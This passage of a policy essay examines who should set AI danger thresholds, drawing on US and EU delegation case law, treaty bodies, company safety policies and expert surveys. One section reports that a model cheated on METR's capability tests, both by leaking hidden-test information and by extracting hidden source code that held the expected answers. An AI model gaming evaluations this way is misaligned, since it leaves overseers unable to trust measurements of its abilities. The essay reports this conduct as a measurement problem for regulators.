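In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, in agreement with miners, fix hours and wages for the rest of the industry. It objected especially that the law gave some companies power over their competitors. Congress then passed a new law, and in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) the Court approved its boards of coal companies, which proposed minimum prices to a federal agency that could accept, reject or change them.

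The 2025 case concerned how far an agency may rely on a private adviser. Phone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A non-profit owned by an association of the companies forecasts the fund's costs and adds up the companies' expected revenue. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the costs by the revenue to set the rate each company pays. If the costs are a quarter of the revenue, a company expecting $100 million in revenue pays $25 million.

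Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress should have capped the charge and that the FCC had let the non-profit set it. The group lost six to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that requiring a cap would do little to protect anyone, since Congress could set an enormous one and let the agency choose any amount below it. She read the instruction to raise "sufficient" money as setting both a minimum and a maximum. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have required Congress to set a tax rate or perhaps a cap, and thought the statute's criteria too loose to restrain the FCC.

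Kagan's opinion would help anyone drafting a law on AI thresholds. She saw no problem with the statute calling the subsidised service an "evolving" level. A fixed description, such as a landline in every home, would have gone out of date. The FCC must still ask whether a service is essential, widely used and affordable. Congress could likewise name the harms and criteria for AI and let the thresholds change.

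Kagan also rejected the complaint that the FCC rubber-stamped the non-profit's forecasts. She considered it enough that the forecasts needed the FCC's approval to take effect, even if the FCC approved them readily. She added that the FCC may reject few forecasts for innocent reasons, such as the non-profit showing officials its drafts first.

### The horse-racing authority

A private body that also enforces its rules is harder to defend in court. In 2020 Congress put a non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and track safety for thoroughbred racing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could check whether the rules fit the statute but could not reject them on policy grounds. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view.

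In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this put a private body above a government agency. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, wording borrowed from the law under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's account of the litigation, reports that all three appeals courts to consider the amended rule-making arrangement have upheld it.

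The courts disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, decided on 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. The Authority and its contractor can investigate, demand records, search barns and impose fines before the FTC sees a case. By the time of the decision, the Authority had listed more than 3,300 enforcement rulings. One veterinarian was fined $5,000 and banned for 14 months after he forgot two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer.

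The Authority answered that the FTC could overturn any sanction afterwards. The judges compared this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the mayor reviewing the fines. The enthusiasts would clearly still be enforcing the law. The FTC also could not fix the problem with a rule requiring the Authority to get permission first, because Congress had assigned the powers in the statute. The SEC, by contrast, can enforce FINRA's rules itself, strip FINRA of its role and remove its directors.

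The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, had reached the opposite result in December 2025. It thought the FTC had enough control because the agency could review each sanction afresh and write rules limiting searches and subpoenas. According to FBT Gibbons, by July 2026 the states that lost there had asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the Fifth Circuit had suspended its own ruling in the meantime.

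The Fifth Circuit also rejected two objections relevant to designing any private body. The concern about competitors in *Carter Coal* did not defeat the law, because the statute bars people with a financial interest in the horses from the Authority's board. The constitutional rules on appointing federal officers did not apply because the Authority is private. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware before the law passed, and the government appoints none of its directors. By contrast, Congress created Amtrak, the passenger railway, and the president appoints most of its board, so courts treat it as part of the government. A law that let the president appoint most of a private AI board would probably bring that board under the appointment rules too.

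### Deference and dismissal

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) weakened expert agencies by ending a 40-year-old practice under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that judges must decide for themselves what the law means. Judges still give weight to an agency's findings of fact, and Congress can still leave a decision to the agency's discretion.

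If a law covered "developers" of AI models with "dangerous biological capability", a court would now decide for itself whether a company that adapts someone else's model is a developer. But if the law told the agency to determine which test results count as dangerous, the court would ask only whether the agency had stayed within its instructions and reasoned sensibly. A legislature that wants experts to choose the threshold therefore has to assign them that decision explicitly in the law.

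Since *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), Congress had been able to stop the president from dismissing members of some commissions without good cause. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, and she sued. *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, reports that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court held that Congress may not give this protection to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

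According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in a companion case. The Federal Reserve was Blinder's model for handing more policy decisions to experts. Congress could create an AI commission with the same kind of staff and mission, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members at will.

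A committee that only gives advice arguably exercises no executive power, so Congress may still be able to protect its members from removal. Congress has not done so for the clean air committee.

### Treaty decisions in American courts

An international body is harder to fit into this scheme because no American official has the final say over it. The leading ruling is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in August 2006. The environmental group argued that EPA had allowed growers more methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, than the parties to the Montreal Protocol permitted. The parties had set conditions in decisions they adopted after the United States ratified the treaty. The court held that these decisions were not law under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them.

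The judges had a constitutional concern, quoted in Opinio Juris' *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006). If the decisions were law, either Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body, or it had let other countries amend a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's approval. To avoid ruling on whether Congress could do either, the judges read the decisions as political commitments between governments. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited".

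In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court similarly held that American courts could not enforce the International Court of Justice's judgment on the rights of Mexican prisoners without further legislation.

Under these rulings, if an international body tightens a limit and the American government does nothing, the United States may be breaking a promise to other countries. But American campaigners cannot use the new limit in court, and companies can ignore it until Congress or an agency turns it into domestic law.

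### The European rules

The European doctrine began with *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, ran a scheme that evened out scrap iron prices among steelmakers, and it let two private-law bodies in Brussels run the levies. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill. The European Court of Justice annulled the bill and held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check against objective criteria. The court reasoned that delegating wide discretion would let another body make economic policy and upset the balance of powers in the treaty.

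The Court later gave public agencies more room. In an emergency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) may ban short selling, which is betting that a price will fall. Britain argued that this was the sort of discretion *Meroni* forbade. In January 2014 the Court upheld the power because the law limited how ESMA could use it. ESMA can act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability, and only if national regulators have not dealt with it adequately. It must consult other bodies first, and a ban lapses after three months unless ESMA renews it.

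General rules follow a different route under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the legislature authorise only the Commission to supplement or amend "non-essential" parts of a law through **delegated acts**. The law must define the aim, content, scope and duration of the power, and may let Parliament or the Council block individual acts or revoke the power. The Commission used this procedure to add AI chips to the export control list.

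The essential parts must stay in the legislation itself. In 2012 the Court annulled rules on sea border patrols because they gave guards powers over people on ships, which involved political choices that only the legislature could make. By the same reasoning, it seems the legislature must decide how great a chance of mass casualties from AI Europe should accept, but the amount of computing power that signals such a risk looks like a detail it could delegate.

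Private organisations nevertheless write much of the detail in European product law. The Commission asks a body such as CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, to write a **harmonised standard**, assesses it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A manufacturer who meets the standard is presumed to comply with the law, as a country is when it follows Codex.

*James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) concerned crushed stone that a builder had put under the floors of a Dublin youth centre. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The contract required stone that met a standard derived from CEN's. The Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, so it could interpret the text even though a private organisation had written it. It stressed that the Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published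 the reference.

People need to be able to read standards that are part of the law, but national standards bodies sell copies. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit, and Right to Know, an Irish one, asked the European Commission for four standards on toys and nickel. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. A private body that relies on income from selling its AI standards should expect similar demands for access.

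Neither ruling settled whether private standard-setting stays within the *Meroni* limits. Its defenders can argue that the Commission decides whether to publish a reference to a standard and that a manufacturer may usually prove compliance some other way. That argument is weaker where following the standard is, in practice, the only affordable way to comply.

### One edition or every future edition

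A law can adopt an outside body's limit in two ways. **Fixed incorporation** adopts the limit as it stands on a particular date. **Automatic incorporation** also adopts any later changes to it.

A 1996 Pennsylvania law told doctors to rate injured workers under "the most recent edition" of a guide by the American Medical Association, a private organisation. The guide was then in its fourth edition, but it had reached its sixth by the time a doctor examined Mary Ann Protz, a school employee with an injured knee. He rated her impairment at 10 per cent, low enough to limit how long she could draw benefits. In 2017 the state's supreme court struck down the provision because it let a private association change the law whenever it liked. The next year the legislature itself chose the sixth edition, passing a new law that named the April 2009 printing.

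That ruling applied a state constitution, but federal agencies face a similar limit. When an agency writes an outside publication into its rules, the Office of the Federal Register restricts the reference to the approved edition and excludes later revisions.

Congress has used automatic incorporation for the ozone treaty, defining the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". The D.C. Circuit (2006) noted this definition without objecting to it, although it refused to treat the parties' other decisions as law. Adjustments still reach American factories through an agency, because the Clean Air Act requires EPA to speed up its own schedule by regulation when the parties speed up theirs. EPA did so in December 1993, about a year after the Copenhagen meeting brought forward the end of CFC production.

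European law has also adopted an outside body's future recommendations. An EU regulation required laboratories to test wine by the methods that the International Organisation of Vine and Wine recommends. The EU was not a member, though most of its states were. Germany objected when the Council fixed a common position for those states before a vote. In 2014 the Court sided with the Council, because the organisation's recommendations would affect the content of EU law. The ruling suggests that governments that adopt an outside body's rules automatically can protect themselves by controlling how their own delegates vote, though this helps only if those delegates have enough votes to decide the result.

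Fixed incorporation keeps the legislature or agency in charge, but the limits it adopts go out of date, as the nuclear lists in UN sanctions did. For AI the delay could be harmful, as Wassenaar's repeated changes to its computer limit suggest. A sensible compromise would be to let an update take effect after a set period unless a named official or legislature objects. American courts would ask whether the official had enough time to review it. The Fifth Circuit accepted a 60-day window for the FTC to review horseracing rules, partly because the FTC could also delay a rule's start.

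### Three designs for an AI threshold body

A government might want an outside body to decide when an AI model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. It could set up an adviser whose proposed limits an agency approves, a private certifier, or a treaty body whose updates bind member states.

An expert body that only advises is the safest choice under both systems. In the United States, Congress would name the harms, state the factors to weigh and let an agency adopt, change or reject the experts' threshold. The agency could accept the advice every time without breaking the rule in *Consumers' Research*. Congress could also require the agency to explain any departure from the advice, as it did for air quality. The main weakness is that, under *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss an agency head who signed a threshold he disliked, so the threshold's independence would depend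 on the White House.

In Europe the Commission would adopt the threshold by delegated act. The AI Act already lets it amend the compute threshold of 10^25 operations this way. The legislature would have to decide the level of acceptable risk itself, and an expert panel could propose the test scores. An EU agency could also issue emergency orders about individual models, as ESMA does about short selling, if the law specified the conditions and made each order temporary.

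Whether US courts would allow a private certifier depends on how much it does. It could probably write the tests, provided an agency could rewrite them. Powers to search an AI company's offices or fine it would probably fail in the Fifth Circuit and might survive in the Sixth, so a national scheme would face litigation from the start. Requiring a private certificate before a model's release would raise the same problem, because a refusal would amount to a ban. Congress could reduce the risk by having the certifier report its results and an agency decide before anything took effect. It should also keep employees and shareholders of AI companies off the certifier's board, since *Carter Coal* concerned firms that regulated their rivals.

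A voluntary certificate would be easier to defend. If it only created a presumption that its holder had taken reasonable care, a company without one could still release its model and argue in court that it had been careful.

Europe is more used to private certifiers. National authorities designate private companies, called notified bodies, to check medical devices and other products before sale. But *Meroni* favours criteria that leave the delegate little discretion. "More than 40 per cent on a named biology test" would fit that far better than "gives a novice meaningful help", but the precise criterion is easier for a company to train around and would go out of date sooner. A legislature that wanted certifiers to use judgement would have to give the Commission or a national authority power to review the substance of their decisions.

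The two systems differ most over treaty bodies, whose decisions have been given more legal effect in Europe. In *Sevince* (1990), a Turkish worker in the Netherlands relied on decisions of a council set up by treaty between Turkey and the European Community. The Court of Justice held that those decisions were part of Community law and that people could rely on their clear and precise terms in national courts. An update from an AI treaty body might have the same effect. The comparison is imperfect because the council with Turkey could decide nothing without Europe's agreement, whereas an AI body that worked by majority vote could overrule Europe.

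In the United States, a treaty body's updates would not bind companies unless Congress had provided for them. Following the model of the ozone law, Congress could define the AI treaty to include later changes to its thresholds, and order an agency to write each change into a regulation within a fixed time. If the agency missed the deadline, a court could order it to act, because the duty would come from a statute, not the treaty body. Opponents would still argue that Congress had let foreign governments write American law, especially after a vote the United States had lost. The D.C. Circuit did not resolve that argument in its 2006 decision.

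## Attempts to give AI lines an outside author, 2023 to 2026

Lawyers can sketch lawful ways for an outside body to set AI thresholds, but for now the companies that build frontier models write most of them and decide when a model has crossed one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three leading developers word their thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold applies when a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Because Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm and OpenAI's on ability, a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's.

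Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy described the cyber ability that concerned the company but left the exact threshold for later. The February 2026 version dropped the category, which Anthropic could do without outside approval. The company still tests for cyber abilities.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that every company would meet and a shared way of measuring it. They would estimate the harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Suppose criminals try a certain attack 10,000 times a year, succeed 1 per cent of the time and do $1 million of damage each time:

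10,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $100 million

If a model raised the success rate to 1.5 per cent, annual harm would rise by $50 million, from $100 million to $150 million. Restricting access to vetted customers might cut that increase to a fifth, or $10 million. People have to choose that fraction and decide whether $10 million is tolerable. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to propose any number. They leave enforcement to an oversight body that does not yet exist.

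### What governments have enacted or signed

The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 training operations, which the European Commission can change by delegated act. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model it considers dangerous, and the Commission may then investigate. The panel cannot change the 10^25 figure or designate a model itself, so its power is advisory, the lowest of the five grades.

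Outside experts had a larger part in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent chairs drafted in 2024 and 2025 after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Developers may rely on the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, so the code is close to a presumptive standard. But under the code, each company must define and justify its own acceptable levels of the most serious risks. The Commission's AI Office can now question those choices.

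American states have mostly done the same. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators chose those numbers, and companies choose the capability thresholds meant to prevent such events. SB 53 requires California's technology department to advise the legislature every year on whether the law's definitions, including its compute threshold, need updating.

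Two other California bills, described here as introduced in 2025, concern private checkers. SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. This would create a presumptive standard like those Codex supplies in trade law, but written by a private body. Its weakness is that developers could look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have the state enrol AI auditors and regulate their conduct, but would not give them a threshold to check companies against.

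The federal government has chosen voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the one-page document commits the companies to safety policies with internal controls, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations. The companies write the policies that the auditors check. No expert body advises on where the limits fall, so the Accord does not reach the lowest grade.

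Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of four senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported in October that nothing released so far gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord. The group is due to report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Clayton has pointed to finance, where regulators and banks worked out risk models together. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission can rewrite the self-regulator's rules. Without a similar supervisor, an AI version would leave the companies jointly setting their own limits.

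Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. This is reasonable, because the president can now probably dismiss the head of any such regulator. But someone would still have to appoint a private standard-setter's members and fund it, and the history of the clean air committee suggests that whoever makes the appointments would influence the limit.

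Bills in Congress would go further. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and let the secretary of a new AI department, a single political appointee, adjust that figure every year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more moderate bill, the FRONTIER Act, is being rewritten to add audits of companies that use AI to build new models. Neither bill has become law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation and can veto their bills.

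Governments have agreed on even less with one another. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. These may help each side warn the other of an accident, but the two countries set no threshold and named nobody to write one.

In October China proposed numeric export limits for AI technologies. The government would set these limits itself, as the EU did with the chip thresholds it adopted outside Wassenaar. The limits could restrict who receives a technology abroad, but not what a company may build or release at home.

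### Whom specialists would trust

The best evidence on whom specialists want to set AI thresholds comes from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people, about 70 per cent of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 of them answered the question about who should set thresholds:

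| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

Survey respondents gave their lowest rating to leaving thresholds to companies alone, which is close to the present arrangement. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds (1.56). For checking whether a model has crossed a threshold, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies (0.79).

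The support for panels is harder to interpret. The survey described them as including governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by AI. Such a panel is closer to a negotiation among interests than to ICRP or JECFA, whose members serve as individual specialists. The survey did not offer a specialist body like these as a choice. Respondents also wanted companies to give input (1.12), despite worrying about conflicts of interest, presumably because companies know most about the models. Support for input from the general public was weaker (0.66).

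The sample leans towards people already involved in AI policy, and more than 60 per cent of respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Respondents from private companies were much less keen than others (0.5 against 1.33) on having a developer notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold.

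### Borrowed institutions

Most proposals for an international body to set AI limits borrow from an existing one. They differ over who would decide the limits, which comparisons with a famous agency can obscure.

| Model | Who would write the line | Who would check | What force it would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Usually left open | International inspectors | Whatever a treaty gave it |
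| Standards body like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Governments, voting on specialists' drafts | National regulators, whom the body audits | States may opt out openly, at a cost in trade |
| Scientific commission | Nobody: it assesses evidence | Nobody | Plain advice |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Governments, by agreement | Not specified | "Robust enforcement mechanisms", not specified |

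The IAEA comparison became popular in May 2023, when OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that work on superintelligence would probably need a similar agency to inspect systems above a certain capability and test whether they met safety standards. But the main nuclear limits came from outside the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons, and supplier states wrote the lists of controlled equipment. A similar agency for AI would supply inspectors, but governments would still need someone to decide what the inspectors should look for.

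Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, argued in June 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI. Measurement is a large part of the difficulty. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of material, the amount from which a bomb might be made, which it puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs, and inspectors can weigh plutonium. But an AI model is a file, so anyone who has it can copy it, and people disagree about which abilities make a model dangerous.

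Defenders of the comparison answer that inspectors can measure the many thousands of chips and the large amounts of electricity that the largest training runs still need. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise maintain that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop frontier models. This is a fair reply about inspection, but it helps less in deciding where to set the limits, because the quantities that are easiest to count, such as computing power, predict harm poorly.

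A second objection concerns which countries would submit to inspection. The nuclear treaty requires safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily. Most of the leading AI developers are in two of those five, the United States and China. An AI treaty with the same kind of exemption would miss the models that matter most. Without that exemption, both countries would have to accept more inspection than they have for their own nuclear weapons.

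ICAO, the United Nations body for civil aviation, is a better model for who should write the limits. Specialists draft its safety standards, and a council of member states adopts them by a two-thirds vote. A country that cannot or will not comply must notify ICAO of the difference. This resembles the duty to explain in American air quality law, except that governments owe it to one another. ICAO also audits national regulators. In August 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international AI organisation that would work this way, certifying countries and leaving each to license its own companies. Countries could then refuse to trade in AI products with those that failed certification.

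Aviation had advantages that AI lacks, though. Every country wanted its aircraft to be able to land abroad, so each had a strong reason to join from the start. Crashes are public, and investigators can usually establish the cause. ICAO typically takes about two years to adopt a standard, which would be slow for a threshold defined by test scores. A body for AI might vote on the acceptable risk and let a technical committee update the tests, but the committee would then hold much of the power.

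On average, respondents to the survey mildly favoured basing AI risk thresholds on those of other safety-critical industries (0.61), but agreed slightly more strongly that those industries' thresholds may not apply to AI (0.82).

The one proposal governments have carried out is a scientific commission. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve as individuals, and a Global Dialogue at which governments discuss AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over US opposition. UN Secretary-General António Guterres says the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

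The UN panel's mandate is to summarise research without prescribing policy. ICRP goes further by recommending numerical limits, whereas the UN panel gives governments no AI threshold to adopt. However, a panel that recommended limits would probably have met even more resistance, and shared evidence could make a later agreement on limits easier.

China has favoured building on the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes a UN-centred system. Academics from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, and Alibaba and Tencent employees contributed. The paper also objects that export controls and "technological blockades" leave less room for cooperation, though China made its own proposal for export limits eleven months later.

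### The end-of-2026 deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The signatories wanted the lines to build on existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments. Read literally, this would make the companies' own wording part of the first draft. The text names no body to write the lines, revise them or decide whether someone has crossed one.

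Whoever did that last job would hold much of the power. At a meeting in March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists had already proposed red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. Under one of them, no AI should be able to replicate or upgrade itself without a person's explicit approval and help. Developers already use AI to help build its successors, so somebody would have to rule on whether an engineer who approves a thousand automated changes at once has explicitly approved each of them. The company and its critics would probably disagree.

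By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement. In September the French AI safety centre CeSIA and two other groups returned to the subject at the General Assembly. In *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones.

A separate negotiation, on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, shows one reason for the delay. Guterres had also wanted a binding deal on these weapons in 2026. The 128 states in the talks decide by consensus. Nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). On 21 November the states agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without settling whether it would be binding.

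Two days later, Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. He asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing declaration is a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres asked for compatible national approaches rather than a single worldwide model, which could leave each government to choose its own thresholds.

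In a video message to the same summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This could put pressure on those who stay out, and if enough large markets joined, it would give a voluntary text some of the force that trade law gave Codex. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework he asked for, which is due around November 2027.

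## What made delegated lines work, and whether frontier AI is alike

If governments write the AI framework that Guterres asked for, they will have to choose a body to set its thresholds or do without one. The experience of seven older bodies offers some guidance.

| Body | Grade of authority | Decision rule | Who picks the members | Time to change a line | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
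| ICRP | Plain advice | Approval by a 13-member commission | The sitting commission | 13 to 17 years between full revisions | Slow to accept evidence of higher risk |
| US biosecurity board (NSABB) | Plain advice | Majority vote | The health secretary | Five years from its definition of risky research to a government policy | Officials could ignore it and let it empty |
| US clean air committee (CASAC) | Advice with a duty to explain | Majority and minority views go to EPA, which decides | The EPA administrator | About three to nine years between decisions on fine particles | New administrations replaced the members |
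| Codex, advised by JECFA | Presumptive standard | Consensus, or else a simple majority | FAO and WHO pick the scientists, governments their delegates | Eleven years for one disputed cattle drug | Countries that lost votes kept their bans |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Political promise | Consensus | Governments | About a year, but no meetings from 1978 to 1991 | A member exempted its own sales |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Political promise | Consensus | Governments | One to three years | One member's veto |
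| Montreal Protocol and its panels | Binding vote | Consensus, or else two-thirds with majorities of rich and poor countries | Governments | About two years from a panel's finding to a binding cut | Generous exemptions for methyl bromide |

ICRP and the nearly dormant biosecurity board have the same grade of authority, so the grade explains little. Other differences between the bodies suggest seven conditions that help a limit to last:

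1. The limit uses a measurable quantity tied to harm. A government can copy 20 millisieverts into law, but it cannot do that with a verdict on one flu paper.
2. The experts do not depend on the people they regulate. American strawberry growers supplied much of the evidence for their own exemptions.
3. The process moves faster than the technology. Wassenaar's computer limit went out of date every few years.
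4. No single member can block a decision. Codex adopted ractopamine limits by two votes, while Russia alone can stop a Wassenaar entry.
5. The adopter is willing to enforce the limit. When China sold reactors to Pakistan, the other nuclear suppliers could only object.
6. The people who must comply can afford to. The largest CFC makers also sold the substitutes, but strawberry growers had nothing to gain from giving up methyl bromide.
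7. Somebody can check. Radiation workers wear badges, and air samples revealed CFC-11 that no country had reported.

These conditions come from seven cases and from hindsight, and no body met all of them. ICRP drew many members from nuclear establishments, yet governments almost everywhere adopted its system, so failing one condition makes a limit harder to sustain but not impossible. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) gave a shorter list of what successful export controls depend on: a group's membership, its goals and targets, and its mechanisms.

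### Three readings for one model

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the tasks to a model. The model's **time horizon** is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it put code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's result depended on how it scored the cheating:

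| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

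Suppose a law required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below that limit by METR's usual method and above it by the other two methods. No way of scoring the cheating is obviously correct. Breaking into a test shows that a model can hack, even if it doesn't show that the model can do the task, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks may care more about the hacking.

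METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was a reasonable expert judgement, but a company could dispute it far more easily than a reading on a radiation badge.

Even with a reliable time horizon, a regulator would not know how much harm to expect. Radiation specialists have a dose-response curve, and under the linear model, going from 10 to 20 millisieverts doubles the added risk of cancer. Nobody can say how much going from a 10-hour time horizon to a 20-hour one changes the risk of a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, although the EU's code of practice calls for companies to use "state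 of the art" methods. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify most of the ways a system might fail, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to do the same.

Cyberattacks are among the better-documented dangers, yet estimates of the damage they already do vary widely. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide for cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. If a rule let AI add 1 per cent to the yearly damage, it would allow $1 billion if the regulator used the low end of the range, $10 billion if it used the high end, and $166 million if it counted only losses reported to the FBI. Anterola and colleagues did not try to estimate harm from AI that automates AI research, and their proposed threshold for it depends instead on whether a model breaks the previous trend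 in AI progress.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes an approach borrowed from aviation. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate, and a statistical test would then calculate an upper bound on the system's true rate without access to its inner workings. This separates the value judgement from the measurement. The approach suits products such as automatic braking systems, the paper's example. But the test covers a system's own errors, and its designers do not claim that it measures deliberate attacks. Many of the thresholds that governments care about concern deliberate misuse of models.

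### Nine doublings in three years

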